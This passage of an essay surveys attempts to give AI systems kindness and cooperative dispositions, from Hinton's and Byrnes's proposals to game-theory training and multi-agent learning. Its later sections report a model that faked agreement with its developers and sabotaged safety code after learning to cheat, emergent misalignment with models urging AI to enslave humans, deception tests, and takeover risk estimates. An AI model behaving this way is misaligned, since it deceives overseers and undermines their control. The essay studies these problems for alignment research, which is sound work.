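Patel objected that care for sentient life might do little for humans even if it worked. If AIs are sentient, most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, trillions or quadrillions of them. Eight billion people would make up about 0.8 percent of sentient beings if there were a trillion AIs, and less than 0.001 percent if there were a quadrillion. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. He added that people might dislike what a very powerful system did if it cared single-mindedly for sentient life, and that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, if it could be done.

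### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to build concern for others into AI. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart agent will soon adopt two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts".

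Hinton was describing an aim that he does not think current systems meet. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that these systems are mainly concerned with whatever goal people give them, not with our well-being.

The comparison with mothers also leaves out how mothers came to care. A human baby carries half of its mother's genes, so by Hamilton's rule selection can favour a large sacrifice for it. An AI shares no genes with its users, so designers would have to create the attachment some other way. Babies also have only limited control over their mothers, since a baby can get fed by crying but doesn't decide where the family lives. If Hinton's proposal succeeded completely, people might be safe and well cared for while the AI made the important decisions.

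The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. According to TechCentral.ie's report of his argument, a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee anything about how it behaves once its incentives change. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes authors who agree with Thagard but think the missing biochemistry is only part of the problem. They also describe simulated emotion as "strategic".

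This objection's point about incentives is stronger than its appeal to chemistry. In the models of guilt, any mechanism that caused the same behaviour would have spread just as well, and an AI that reliably protected people could keep them safe whatever it was made of. But an AI that acts lovingly because its trainers reward it is cooperating instrumentally, and it may stop when the rewards stop. An AI whose goals include people's welfare would not have that reason to stop. The two might behave identically throughout training, so Hinton's proposal needs a way to produce an AI that cares about people's welfare and to distinguish it from one that cooperates for rewards.

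### Writing a reward function for sympathy

Byrnes has spent years on how one might build an AI that cares about others. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view that the brain consists of two interacting systems. A learning system learns nearly everything from experience, like an artificial neural network. A mostly hardwired steering system sends the reward signals that determine which goals the learning system acquires. In an AI built this way, programmers would write a reward function as the equivalent of the steering system. If they knew which signals make people kind, they could try to write something similar.

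How evolution did this is puzzling. Sutskever said in the interview that a liking for certain smells is easy to explain, since genes can connect the nose to the reward system. But the body has no sensor for being in good standing with one's friends, so the brain has to work this out from many pieces of information. He had wondered whether genes reward activity in a fixed place in the brain, but gave up the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

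*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes an answer built on two signals. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" is the same signal when the friend is thinking about *you*. It makes people want to be liked, and eventually to be the sort of person the people they admire would approve of. Both signals have reversed versions for enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights. Byrnes would leave the reversed versions out of an AI, but they count against Sutskever's route because a brain that has them can model another's suffering well and still take pleasure in it.

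Either signal would be dangerous alone. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would try to maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. One that only wanted approval might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes that each signal can limit the other, because an AI that took pride in respecting people's wishes would refuse to drug them. Sympathy would have to be strong enough to have an effect without overwhelming everything else. Some setting in that range should work, but nobody knows which.

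A superintelligent AI would also be much more powerful than the people whose approval it wanted. If it could hide its lies perfectly, lying would not damage its reputation, and it would lose any honesty that depended on the risk of being caught.

Byrnes argues both sides of this question in a dialogue with himself. He is unusually scrupulous about lying, and when tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. He concludes that this comes from wanting to see himself as honest rather than from fear of exposure, because he dreads being caught even in lies the other person wouldn't mind, and he happily disagrees with people in public when he knows they will think less of him. Such a motive works even if nobody else is checking. He thinks motives like this can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. One man's introspection is weak evidence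 for how a machine would turn out, and Byrnes asks readers to criticize his ideas.

Byrnes suspects that an AI's pride should grow out of something it already enjoys. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. Bob may take up wine because the people he admires are impressed by it. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and end up proud of being like them. An AI that learned honesty the first way, from a supervisor's approval, would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the supervisor reacts to how it comes across. Byrnes would rather start with an AI that hates being confused and loves to understand things, and let it develop pride in telling others the truth. He admits that the scheme looks convoluted and that he doesn't know whether it would survive new technologies and the AI's ability to modify itself.

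The AI would also have to sympathise with people in particular. Human brains seem to recognise other humans by their faces, voices, movements and touch. These cues leave room for disagreement, so some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't. An AI that cared about too few things might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, while one that cared about too many might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would train the AI's detectors for people on human faces and speech, and would rely on people's own concern for animals to protect animals.

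### Raising agents together

Another way to get social instincts would be to let them evolve again. Developers could put many AI agents in a simulated world where cooperation helps them succeed, keep the most successful, and repeat. Byrnes thinks this would probably not produce human-like instincts, and that even success could be useless to humans. The agents would have learned to treat one another well as rough equals with something to trade. They would need a way to recognise fellow agents, and evolved recognition tends to rely on crude cues. Nobody can say in advance whether they would classify a human as a friend, an enemy, or a thing to which their social instincts don't apply. People react to animals in all of these ways, keeping some as pets and raising others on factory farms.

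A critic replied to Byrnes that agents which grew up among realistic simulated humans would need a strangely specific detector to treat real humans differently. People, after all, readily see minds in animals and even in objects. This is a fair answer if the simulated humans are convincing and the agents depend on them, but not if the agents deal only with each other. In that case the animal evidence favours Byrnes, since even vampire bats prefer familiar companions to strangers of their own species.

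Another version of the idea is to raise an AI in a loving human family. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, objected that children respond to love because their genes prepare them to, and that an AI would respond only if someone had built the response into it. Wolves and chimpanzees raised in human homes do not grow up to be like human children, and some have badly injured their owners. Byrnes agrees and adds that the effects of an upbringing may not last. Grown children who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them and adopt ones that suit them better. An AI that kept learning after its release could do the same, and Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition would push such systems towards selfishness.

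### Whether human kindness was an accident

Soares also argues that kindness was only one possible way for our ancestors to leave more descendants. It presumably worked by making them easier to trust and so better at forming alliances. A reputation for honesty or a mind that others found easy to read could have done the same. Training that rewards an AI for working well with others may therefore produce one of these instead of kindness. The game models support this argument. In the model of cooperating without looking, for instance, a firm habit of never considering betrayal worked as well as affection.

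Soares also claims that minds that do adopt each other's goals can differ widely in how much weight they give to others, how long they stay patient, which kinds of cheating they notice and how they guard against exploitation. Human kindness is one specific combination of these traits, and a mind with a different combination might not seem kind to us. It might also fail in ways we don't expect. People know roughly how power corrupts humans and have some defences against it, but an AI might have a different weakness that nobody would recognise until it affected the AI's behaviour.

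A commenter on the essay accepted much of this but objected to its title, arguing that niceness is contingent rather than unnatural because it appears often and reliably in nature. The animal evidence fits this view. In tests, marmosets readily gave food to companions, while chimpanzees, which are cleverer, did not. Kindness seems to arise under particular conditions, and an AI's training may or may not include equivalent ones.

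Some optimists reply that training should be compared to the learning a person does in one lifetime, not to evolution. Byrnes agrees that the two kinds of learning are similar but thinks this helps the optimists' case less than they suppose, because inborn drives guide a child's learning. The strength of those drives varies a great deal between sociopaths, autistic people and everybody else, yet all three groups include highly competent people. An AI could therefore presumably be just as competent without any of those drives.

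In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether the differences matter. He suggests that an AI could be safe without sharing human motives, as long as it behaves safely in the situations it actually meets that give it a chance to go rogue. Even an alien form of conscientiousness might be enough. If so, Soares could be right that an AI's kindness would differ from ours in many details, and the result might still be acceptable. Carlsmith accepts that an AI might still find a harmful plan that its scruples don't forbid, or pretend to have scruples during training.

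### What happens when the AI reflects

Soares's last claim is that an AI might lose its kindness by thinking about it. Training might give it a kind motive that operates only in some circumstances. For example, it might be considerate when reasoning about a particular person but recommend unkind actions when reasoning about game theory in the abstract. If it noticed the conflict, it might decide that the game theory was right and replace its kindness with other ways of getting equally good results from people. Or it might find that it cared about a smiling person in front of its camera but not about people far away. Human philosophers who notice this inconsistency often conclude that we should care about distant people too, but the AI might resolve it by ceasing to care about the nearby person as well.

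One of Soares's own examples shows reflection working in the other direction. Someone who loves mocking a rival group, but has a slight doubt about it, may think it over and stop, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. Soares uses the example to show that you can't tell from a motive's strength whether it will survive reflection. But it also means that a small amount of kindness could grow. The argument implies that an AI's eventual values are hard to predict, which is bad news mainly if, as Soares believes, far more of the possible outcomes are bad for people than good.

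Hinton offered a reply when he said that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they don't want us to die. A mother offered a pill that would stop her loving her son would refuse it, because she still loves him and can foresee that he would be worse off. An AI with a strong and consistent concern for people would have the same reason to protect that concern. The reply is less helpful in the case Soares describes, where the AI's kindness is patchy and conflicts with its other motives, because then no single motive determines which ones the AI keeps.

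### The case for a little kindness

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, has argued that AIs may well turn out at least slightly kind. By kindness he means caring a little about what existing weak creatures want, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a large sacrifice. He was disputing the claim that an AI that had taken over would care so little about people that it would use them for raw materials.

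Even a trivial effort by an AI could matter a great deal to people. Earth receives slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could capture all the Sun's light would give up less than a billionth of its energy by leaving people their daylight. Christiano thinks humanity would use much more than a millionth of its resources to protect weaker creatures. He finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we know.

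Christiano thinks selection doesn't settle the matter, because such a small amount of kindness puts an agent at almost no disadvantage. That leaves us to guess which minds training tends to produce. He sees several influences in people's favour, including that developers train AIs to imitate humans, who are somewhat kind, and that being kind to humans is a very good strategy during training.

Yudkowsky listed about ten peculiarities that made humans kind, among them the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to understand others, and religion. He concluded that machine learning would almost certainly not reproduce them. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same list, because he disagrees about how the causes combine. Suppose a new kind of mind has a 20 percent chance of sharing each of ten causes. If any one of them can produce a little kindness by itself, the chance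 of some kindness is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If kindness needs all ten together, the chance is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. Christiano believes the causes mostly contribute separately, but no one has evidence precise enough to show whether he is right.

Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. If kindness often lowered an AI's score, enough training would remove it. He doubts that ordinary training works like that, but agrees it would happen if developers trained an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

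Soares replied that caring about what weak creatures want can mean many things, most of which would turn out badly for them. An AI might grant people's wishes literally, so that only the most careful wishers survived. It would also have to decide whether a baby wants to grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He suspects that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. Christiano answered that when ordinary people find that their help is unwelcome, they try something else. He added that avoiding an outcome that people would consider as bad as murder should not require a perfect theory of what they want.

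Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised a different objection. An AI that thought carefully about kindness might see no reason to favour existing creatures over better ones it could create, so what began as kindness could lead it to replace humanity. Christiano called this a claim about where moral reflection leads, and doubted that people who reflected for a long time would lose 99 percent of their concern for existing creatures. But the objection does limit the argument about sunlight. A billionth of the light is little to give up only for an AI that sets some resources aside for people in particular, because an impartial AI would consider what else that light could support.

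Even so, Christiano is not an optimist about AI in general. In the same exchange, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), both he and Hinton had "chilling messages" about the difficulty of aligning AI with human interests. The exchange shifted Soares slightly. He came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI with the wrong goals would keep people alive, though he expected it to reshape them to suit itself.

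## Whether trained cooperation carries over to new situations

An AI that cooperates in training may have learned something narrower than a disposition to cooperate, such as which answer earns points in one game. To find out, researchers have to vary the game, the partners, the stakes and the description of the situation, and see whether the AI still cooperates. They also need to test what it does when nobody could detect a defection.

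An agent that wanted others to do well would not cooperate everywhere, because in some games the move that counted as cooperation in training leaves everyone worse off. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tests language models in social dilemmas with realistic moral framings and various kinds of partner. It notes that earlier studies found ethical constraints can make models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit.

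### Rewarding moral choices in a game

Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues tried to teach cooperation directly. They fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemma 2 model, meaning that they gave an already trained model some further training, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, mutual defection 1, and exploiting a cooperator 4, with 0 for the victim. The prompt called the two moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model couldn't simply repeat what it had read about it. The researchers compared four rewards:

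| Reward | How the model scored | What it learned against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | its own points | to defect |
| Rule | minus 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated | to keep the rule almost always, and to cooperate even when the rule allowed defection |
| Collective | both players' points added together | to cooperate |
| Selfish plus rule | its own points, minus the same penalty | to cooperate about half the time, while mostly keeping the rule |

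The selfish model scored poorly even on its own reward, because lasting cooperation with tit for tat earns 3 points a round and lasting defection earns only 1. The reward after each move covered only that round, which may be why the model never learned to account for later rounds. When the researchers switched a selfish model to one of the two purely moral rewards halfway through training, it later played much like models trained only on that reward.

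Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves and a partner that played at random. Models trained on the rule still almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated. Models trained on the collective reward cooperated nearly all the time in every game. This was a mistake in one game, where two players who both "defect" get 4 points each, two who both "cooperate" get 1 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. Against a random partner, "defecting" yields an average total of 4 points and "cooperating" a total of 1. The models had learned to cooperate, which happened to produce the highest total in training, rather than to choose whichever move gave the highest total.

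Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned which labels and positions to choose. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the action names, the selfish models kept choosing the name that had meant defection and so looked very moral, while the morally trained models looked worse. Reversing the rows and columns of the payoff table also made the selfish models appear more cooperative than the moral ones. In an everyday version, the models could clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to do it alone. Their choices were closer to random, though the moral models still leaned towards helping. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar to show that the moral framework generalises, and these failures support that criticism.

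Models can also be fine-tuned on examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training two versions of GPT-4o on choices generated from formulas. The selfish formula counts only the player's own payoff. The *Homo moralis* formula, with a degree of morality of 1/2, gives equal weight to that payoff and to the payoff the player would get if its partner made the same choice. A fairly small set of examples changed the model's behaviour substantially, but both versions sometimes failed to make the best choice under their formula, given their stated expectations of the other player.

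The more recent *Pedagogical Games* reports that training a language model only on numerical games, with moral rewards but no moral language, reduced its harmful actions by up to 35 percent in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, not on games of reciprocity between pairs, and when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability. Tennant and colleagues had used a game between pairs, in which a model can do well by attending to one partner's last move. A public goods game involves a whole group, which may be why it teaches something more general. However, a reduction in harmful actions does not show that the model would give anything up to help someone.

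*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* proposes using simulated conversations to give models a motive to maximise the reward of others. The difficulty, as the coordination game shows, is that a model trained on a reward that measures other people's welfare may learn a habit that correlated with the reward instead of the aim behind it.

### Making "self" and "other" overlap

One experiment roughly parallels Sutskever's suggestion that empathy comes from modelling others with one's own circuits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to represent themselves and others more similarly. They gave a model pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about, such as "You intend to steal the vase" and "Bob intends to steal the vase", followed by a question about which room to recommend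 to the would-be thief. They then adjusted the model to reduce the difference between the internal activity the two sentences produced at one layer.

In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which room it is in, and Bob asks. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers also tried two different stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which the models had deceived Bob at least 98 percent of the time before fine-tuning. The table shows how often they deceived him:

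| Model | Burglar, before | Burglar, when asked to be honest | Burglar, after fine-tuning | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 73% | 17% | 99.7% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9% | 0% | 7% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% | 0.5% |

The two larger models' honesty carried over almost completely to the new stories, but the smallest model deceived Bob in the treasure hunt as often as before. Scores on a general test of ability hardly changed for Mistral and fell by about 5 percent for the others.

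It is less clear whether the models became kinder. No one would deliberately send themselves to the wrong room, so a model that processes "Bob" much as it processes "yourself" will give Bob the right answer whether or not it cares about him. At least 95 percent of the time, all three models could still say where Bob believed an object was, so they had not simply confused him with themselves. But the tests measured only deception, not whether a model would give something up for Bob.

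Overlap and honesty are also only loosely linked. Gemma became far more honest, but the average difference between "self" and "other" shrank in one type of layer and not in another. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method for relying on intuition and on finding the right representations inside the model. That reliance matters because the change in overlap can depend on the type of layer, as it did in Gemma.

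Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that earned extra reward for luring a partner to a false target. When they added the overlap objective, the agent behaved much like an honest one, even though deception still earned the extra reward. Because the overlap training and the reward operated together, the experiment doesn't show whether the honesty would last after the overlap training stopped. Agents trained without an incentive to deceive also had more overlap than deceptive ones, and average overlap across 500 or more episodes was enough to distinguish the two every time. If the same were true of advanced models, measuring overlap could expose a deceptive agent whose behaviour looked fine. But the agents in this test had only 128 artificial neurons between input and output, and the researchers haven't yet tried the method on models that conceal their intentions over long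 periods.

A more capable AI might notice that it is not Bob and undo the effect, which is a version of Soares's worry about reflection. Supporters of the method reply that it does not reward outward behaviour, so it gives a model less reason to learn merely to look honest, which could be true even if the worry is also right.

### How bad traits spread

Moral training on games has had patchy effects outside them, but the effects of a small amount of bad training can spread widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, declaring that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. The fine-tuned model gave such answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, and the original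 model to none, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026) of the follow-up paper by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

When the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security, the same code did not make the model misbehave elsewhere. The model seems to have generalised from what the code implied about the motives of whoever wrote it, not just from the code itself.

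Anthropic reported a similar effect in November 2025, in a setting closer to ordinary development. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where they worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to fake agreement with its developers' goals and to sabotage code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

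One explanation is that a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, and later training selects among them. Someone who secretly gives clients dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives some evidence for this. Its researchers found several patterns of internal activity that grew stronger after a model trained on bad advice. These patterns were associated with villainous characters and helped to cause the bad behaviour. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that reinforcement learning can have the same effect on reasoning models. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. It also cites evidence that the resulting characters differ. Models trained on insecure code tend to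 seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice recommend directly harmful things.

Good behavior learned in pretraining can be lost in later fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that a model behaved better at first if its pretraining included extra material about well-behaved AI. When the researchers then fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports, it became misaligned just as models without the extra material did. A cooperative disposition learned by imitating decent people might be similarly easy to overwrite.

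### Whether good traits spread in the same way

If training selects a character, a few good examples should also have wide effects. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), using a version of Mistral 7B that would help with almost anything. They wrote four sets of principles. Three came from moral philosophy and stressed consequences, duties or virtues, and the fourth described an assistant that defers to humans. They fine-tuned copies of the model on 1,000 examples each. Half were ordinary helpful answers. The other half were responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts, and had been revised to follow one set of principles.

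Every copy became safer across a broad range of harmful requests, including a kind the researchers had carefully removed from its training. A copy trained on harassment, for example, also improved on requests for help with weapons. The copies also adopted the outlook behind their principles. Those trained on consequentialist answers about harassment or crime later endorsed consequentialist statements more often than statements about duty. The principles that worked best when training covered every kind of harm did not always carry over best from a single kind, so a developer who checks only familiar cases could choose the wrong ones.

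Good traits can therefore spread from narrow training, but this test was much easier than a test of cooperation would be. Turning down a harmful request doesn't require the model to sacrifice anything, and a general habit of refusing would produce some of the same improvement. The model also started with no safety training, so it had much room to improve. Nobody has yet shown that training a model to make sacrifices in one setting makes it do so everywhere. For a fair comparison with emergent misalignment, researchers would need to train one copy of a model to share even when that leaves it with less, train another copy to exploit its partners, and give both the same unfamiliar tasks.

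The results on motives suggest how to write the examples for such training. If a model generalises the apparent reason for an act, examples in which an agent shares because sharing helps it win might teach the model to look for whatever helps it win. Examples in which the agent shares because its partner is in need might generalise better, though they could also teach the model only to talk about need.

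### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Ordinary commercial models cooperate a good deal without special training. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that cooperation responds to circumstances, using a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe wipes it all out with probability p.

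If every player contributes a fair share of 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk. That is 36 units when the risk is 10 percent and 4 when it is 90 percent. So contributing makes the group better off only when the risk is above 50 percent, and at zero risk it helps nobody.

Across 3,950 games, the researchers varied the risk, the wording of the rules, the stated goal and the other players. These are the average contributions per player when all six were copies of the same model:

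| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Told only its own cash matters, no risk | Same, 10% risk | Same, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

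With the usual prompt, four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed when there was no risk. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target half the time at 90 percent risk and never at 10 percent. Deleting two phrases that suggested an equal split did not lower any model's contributions, so the models weren't just following that hint. Most models also still contributed at zero risk when moral words such as "must" were replaced with neutral ones. Stating a selfish goal changed the models' behavior, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from contributing little at low risk to a fair share at high risk.

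The models responded to their partners. When the researchers put one model beside five simple programs that always contributed the same amount, the programs' behaviour explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while the level of risk explained at most 5 percent. Several models contributed less when their partners contributed more. Qwen3-235B contributed more when its partners contributed nothing, and it and Grok 4.20 often kept contributing after the outcome was already certain.

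Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, whether or not the group still needed its contribution to reach the target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

This steady giving partly fits the definition of a cooperative disposition, since it doesn't depend on the models working out each time that cooperation benefits them. But it is poor evidence of concern for others, because four of the five models gave just as readily when giving helped nobody. Telling the models to care only about their own cash greatly reduced this wasted giving in Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave a fair share whenever there was a risk, and Grok 4.20 hardly changed.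 Giving under risk need not show concern for the group either, since a selfish player who dreaded losing everything might do the same.

How much history a model is shown may also matter. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that when the open model GPT-OSS-20B played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without step-by-step reasoning, it cooperated 99 percent of the time when shown one past round and 25 percent when shown 80. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated almost every time regardless of how much history they were shown, so a short test would not have revealed the difference between them and GPT-OSS-20B.

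### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

In separate conversations, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether contributing fair shares or contributing nothing earned more on average. Three of the five mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount in the game. A very cautious player might do that too, so this result alone doesn't show that the models' knowledge didn't influence their choices.

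More worryingly, work published in October 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggests that a model can judge an act harmful when asked about it and still carry it out.

Questionnaires are a weak test of cooperative motives because a model could endorse all the right statements and still act against them. Del Pinal and colleagues measured their models' ethical outlook partly by asking which statements they would endorse.

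Observing what a model does is a better test, but only if the model can't distinguish the test from real work. Such tests get harder to build as models get better at detecting them.

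## What happens when AI agents learn or compete among themselves

Testing one model at a time cannot show what many agents will do once they adapt to each other. Other agents may learn to exploit a cooperative agent, or its users may replace it with one that earns more. Researchers have studied both processes, first with simple learners and more recently with language models.

### Why selfish learners settle on defection

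A Q-learner, one of the simplest agents that learn by reinforcement, keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and eventually chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose Alice and Bob are both Q-learners playing the donation game. Whatever Bob does, Alice's estimate for defecting ends up higher than her estimate for cooperating by c, so she learns to defect, and so does he. The same constant gap eliminates cooperators in a well-mixed population.

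An agent that remembers the last round and values later ones could learn that defection brings retaliation, but only if its partner already retaliates. Early in training, the partner's moves don't depend on the agent's, so the agent gets nothing in return for cooperating. The agent has usually learned to defect before its partner learns to punish defection.

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind moved such dilemmas from payoff tables into small video games. They called these sequential social dilemmas, because cooperating in them takes a series of moves. In one game, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. Whether larger neural networks made agents more cooperative depended on what the game rewarded. Agents with larger networks fired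 more in the apple game, but hunted together more in a second game that rewarded hunting as a pair.

### Rewards that take others into account

In 2019, Jane Wang, Edward Hughes and colleagues tried to evolve agents motivated by something other than their own score. They gave each agent a second neural network that produced an internal reward based on how well the other agents had recently done. The agents learned to play during their lifetimes, while evolution selected the reward networks. In one game, apples grew only if an agent cleaned a river, but cleaning earned no points.

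When each agent had its own reward network and the researchers formed groups at random, the agents did no better at the river game than purely selfish learners. Cooperation evolved only when the researchers either grouped cooperative agents together or gave all members of a group the same reward network and selected networks by the whole group's success. The first change is assortment and the second is competition between groups, so the biological conditions mattered here too.

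Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, instead wrote concern for others directly into the reward. They gave each agent a string of artificial genes and defined h as the share of genes that two agents have in common. An agent's reward was

own payoff + h × partner's payoff

In the donation game, cooperating changes this reward by hb − c, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of relatedness.

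The researchers tested 64 Q-learners, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. Agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents for which h was greater than c/b, which with b = 3 and c = 1 meant those that shared at least three of their six genes. Without the added term, every agent defected against every other. The rule also allows an agent to cooperate with two others that defect against each other, which cannot happen when designers divide agents into teams.

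Cooperation follows almost directly from this reward, so the experiment mainly confirms that learners pursue what designers reward. The measure h also counts genes that match by chance, which biological relatedness excludes. Two random strings of six genes match in three places on average, so a typical pair of strangers has an h of 1/2. Designers can therefore make agents care about strangers in a way that natural selection would not favour.

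### Learners that influence each other's learning

Selfish learners can also learn to cooperate if they take into account how their behaviour changes what their partners learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues built such learners in 2018. Suppose Alice and Bob are two of them. When Alice adjusts her strategy, she considers its effect on both her current payoff and Bob's next adjustment. If she cooperates only when he does, his attempts to raise his own payoff will lead him to cooperate more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two of these learners ended up playing something close to tit for tat, while ordinary learners mostly defected.

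This method required Alice to know how Bob learns. In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to infer how a partner learns from a long record of its play. In 2026, Marissa Weis, Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against a wide variety of partners, so they had to work out during each match whom they were facing. In both studies, extortion led to cooperation. An agent that adapts quickly is easy to extort, so its partner learns to extort it. When both agents adapt and extort, each pushes the other towards cooperation. These agents can yield to each other, whereas extortioners with fixed strategies eventually stop cooperating when they meet.

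All these learners wanted only their own reward, so what they learned was instrumental cooperation. It depends on having a partner that will respond.

### Strategies written by language models

Language models begin with extensive knowledge about cooperation, including the literature on the prisoner's dilemma. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if people used such models to write strategies and kept the ones that did best. They used ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

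The researchers told each model to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in ordinary language, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. One kind of prompt described the game directly, a second also had the model criticise and revise its strategy, and a third disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of attitude and prompt, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into computer programs. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about scientists sharing their findings, so the researchers replaced the scientists with commercial engineers.

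Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. With the direct prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in at least 98 percent of rounds. Most began by cooperating and then played something like tit for tat. The similarity between cooperative and neutral strategies suggests that the models leaned towards reciprocity even when they weren't asked to cooperate.

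ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat the others head to head but did worse overall. When an aggressive strategy played a cooperative one, it averaged 2.09 points a round and the cooperative one 1.55, while two cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 each. But against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive strategy averaged 1.81 and a cooperative one only 1.55, so a population of aggressive players was evolutionarily stable.

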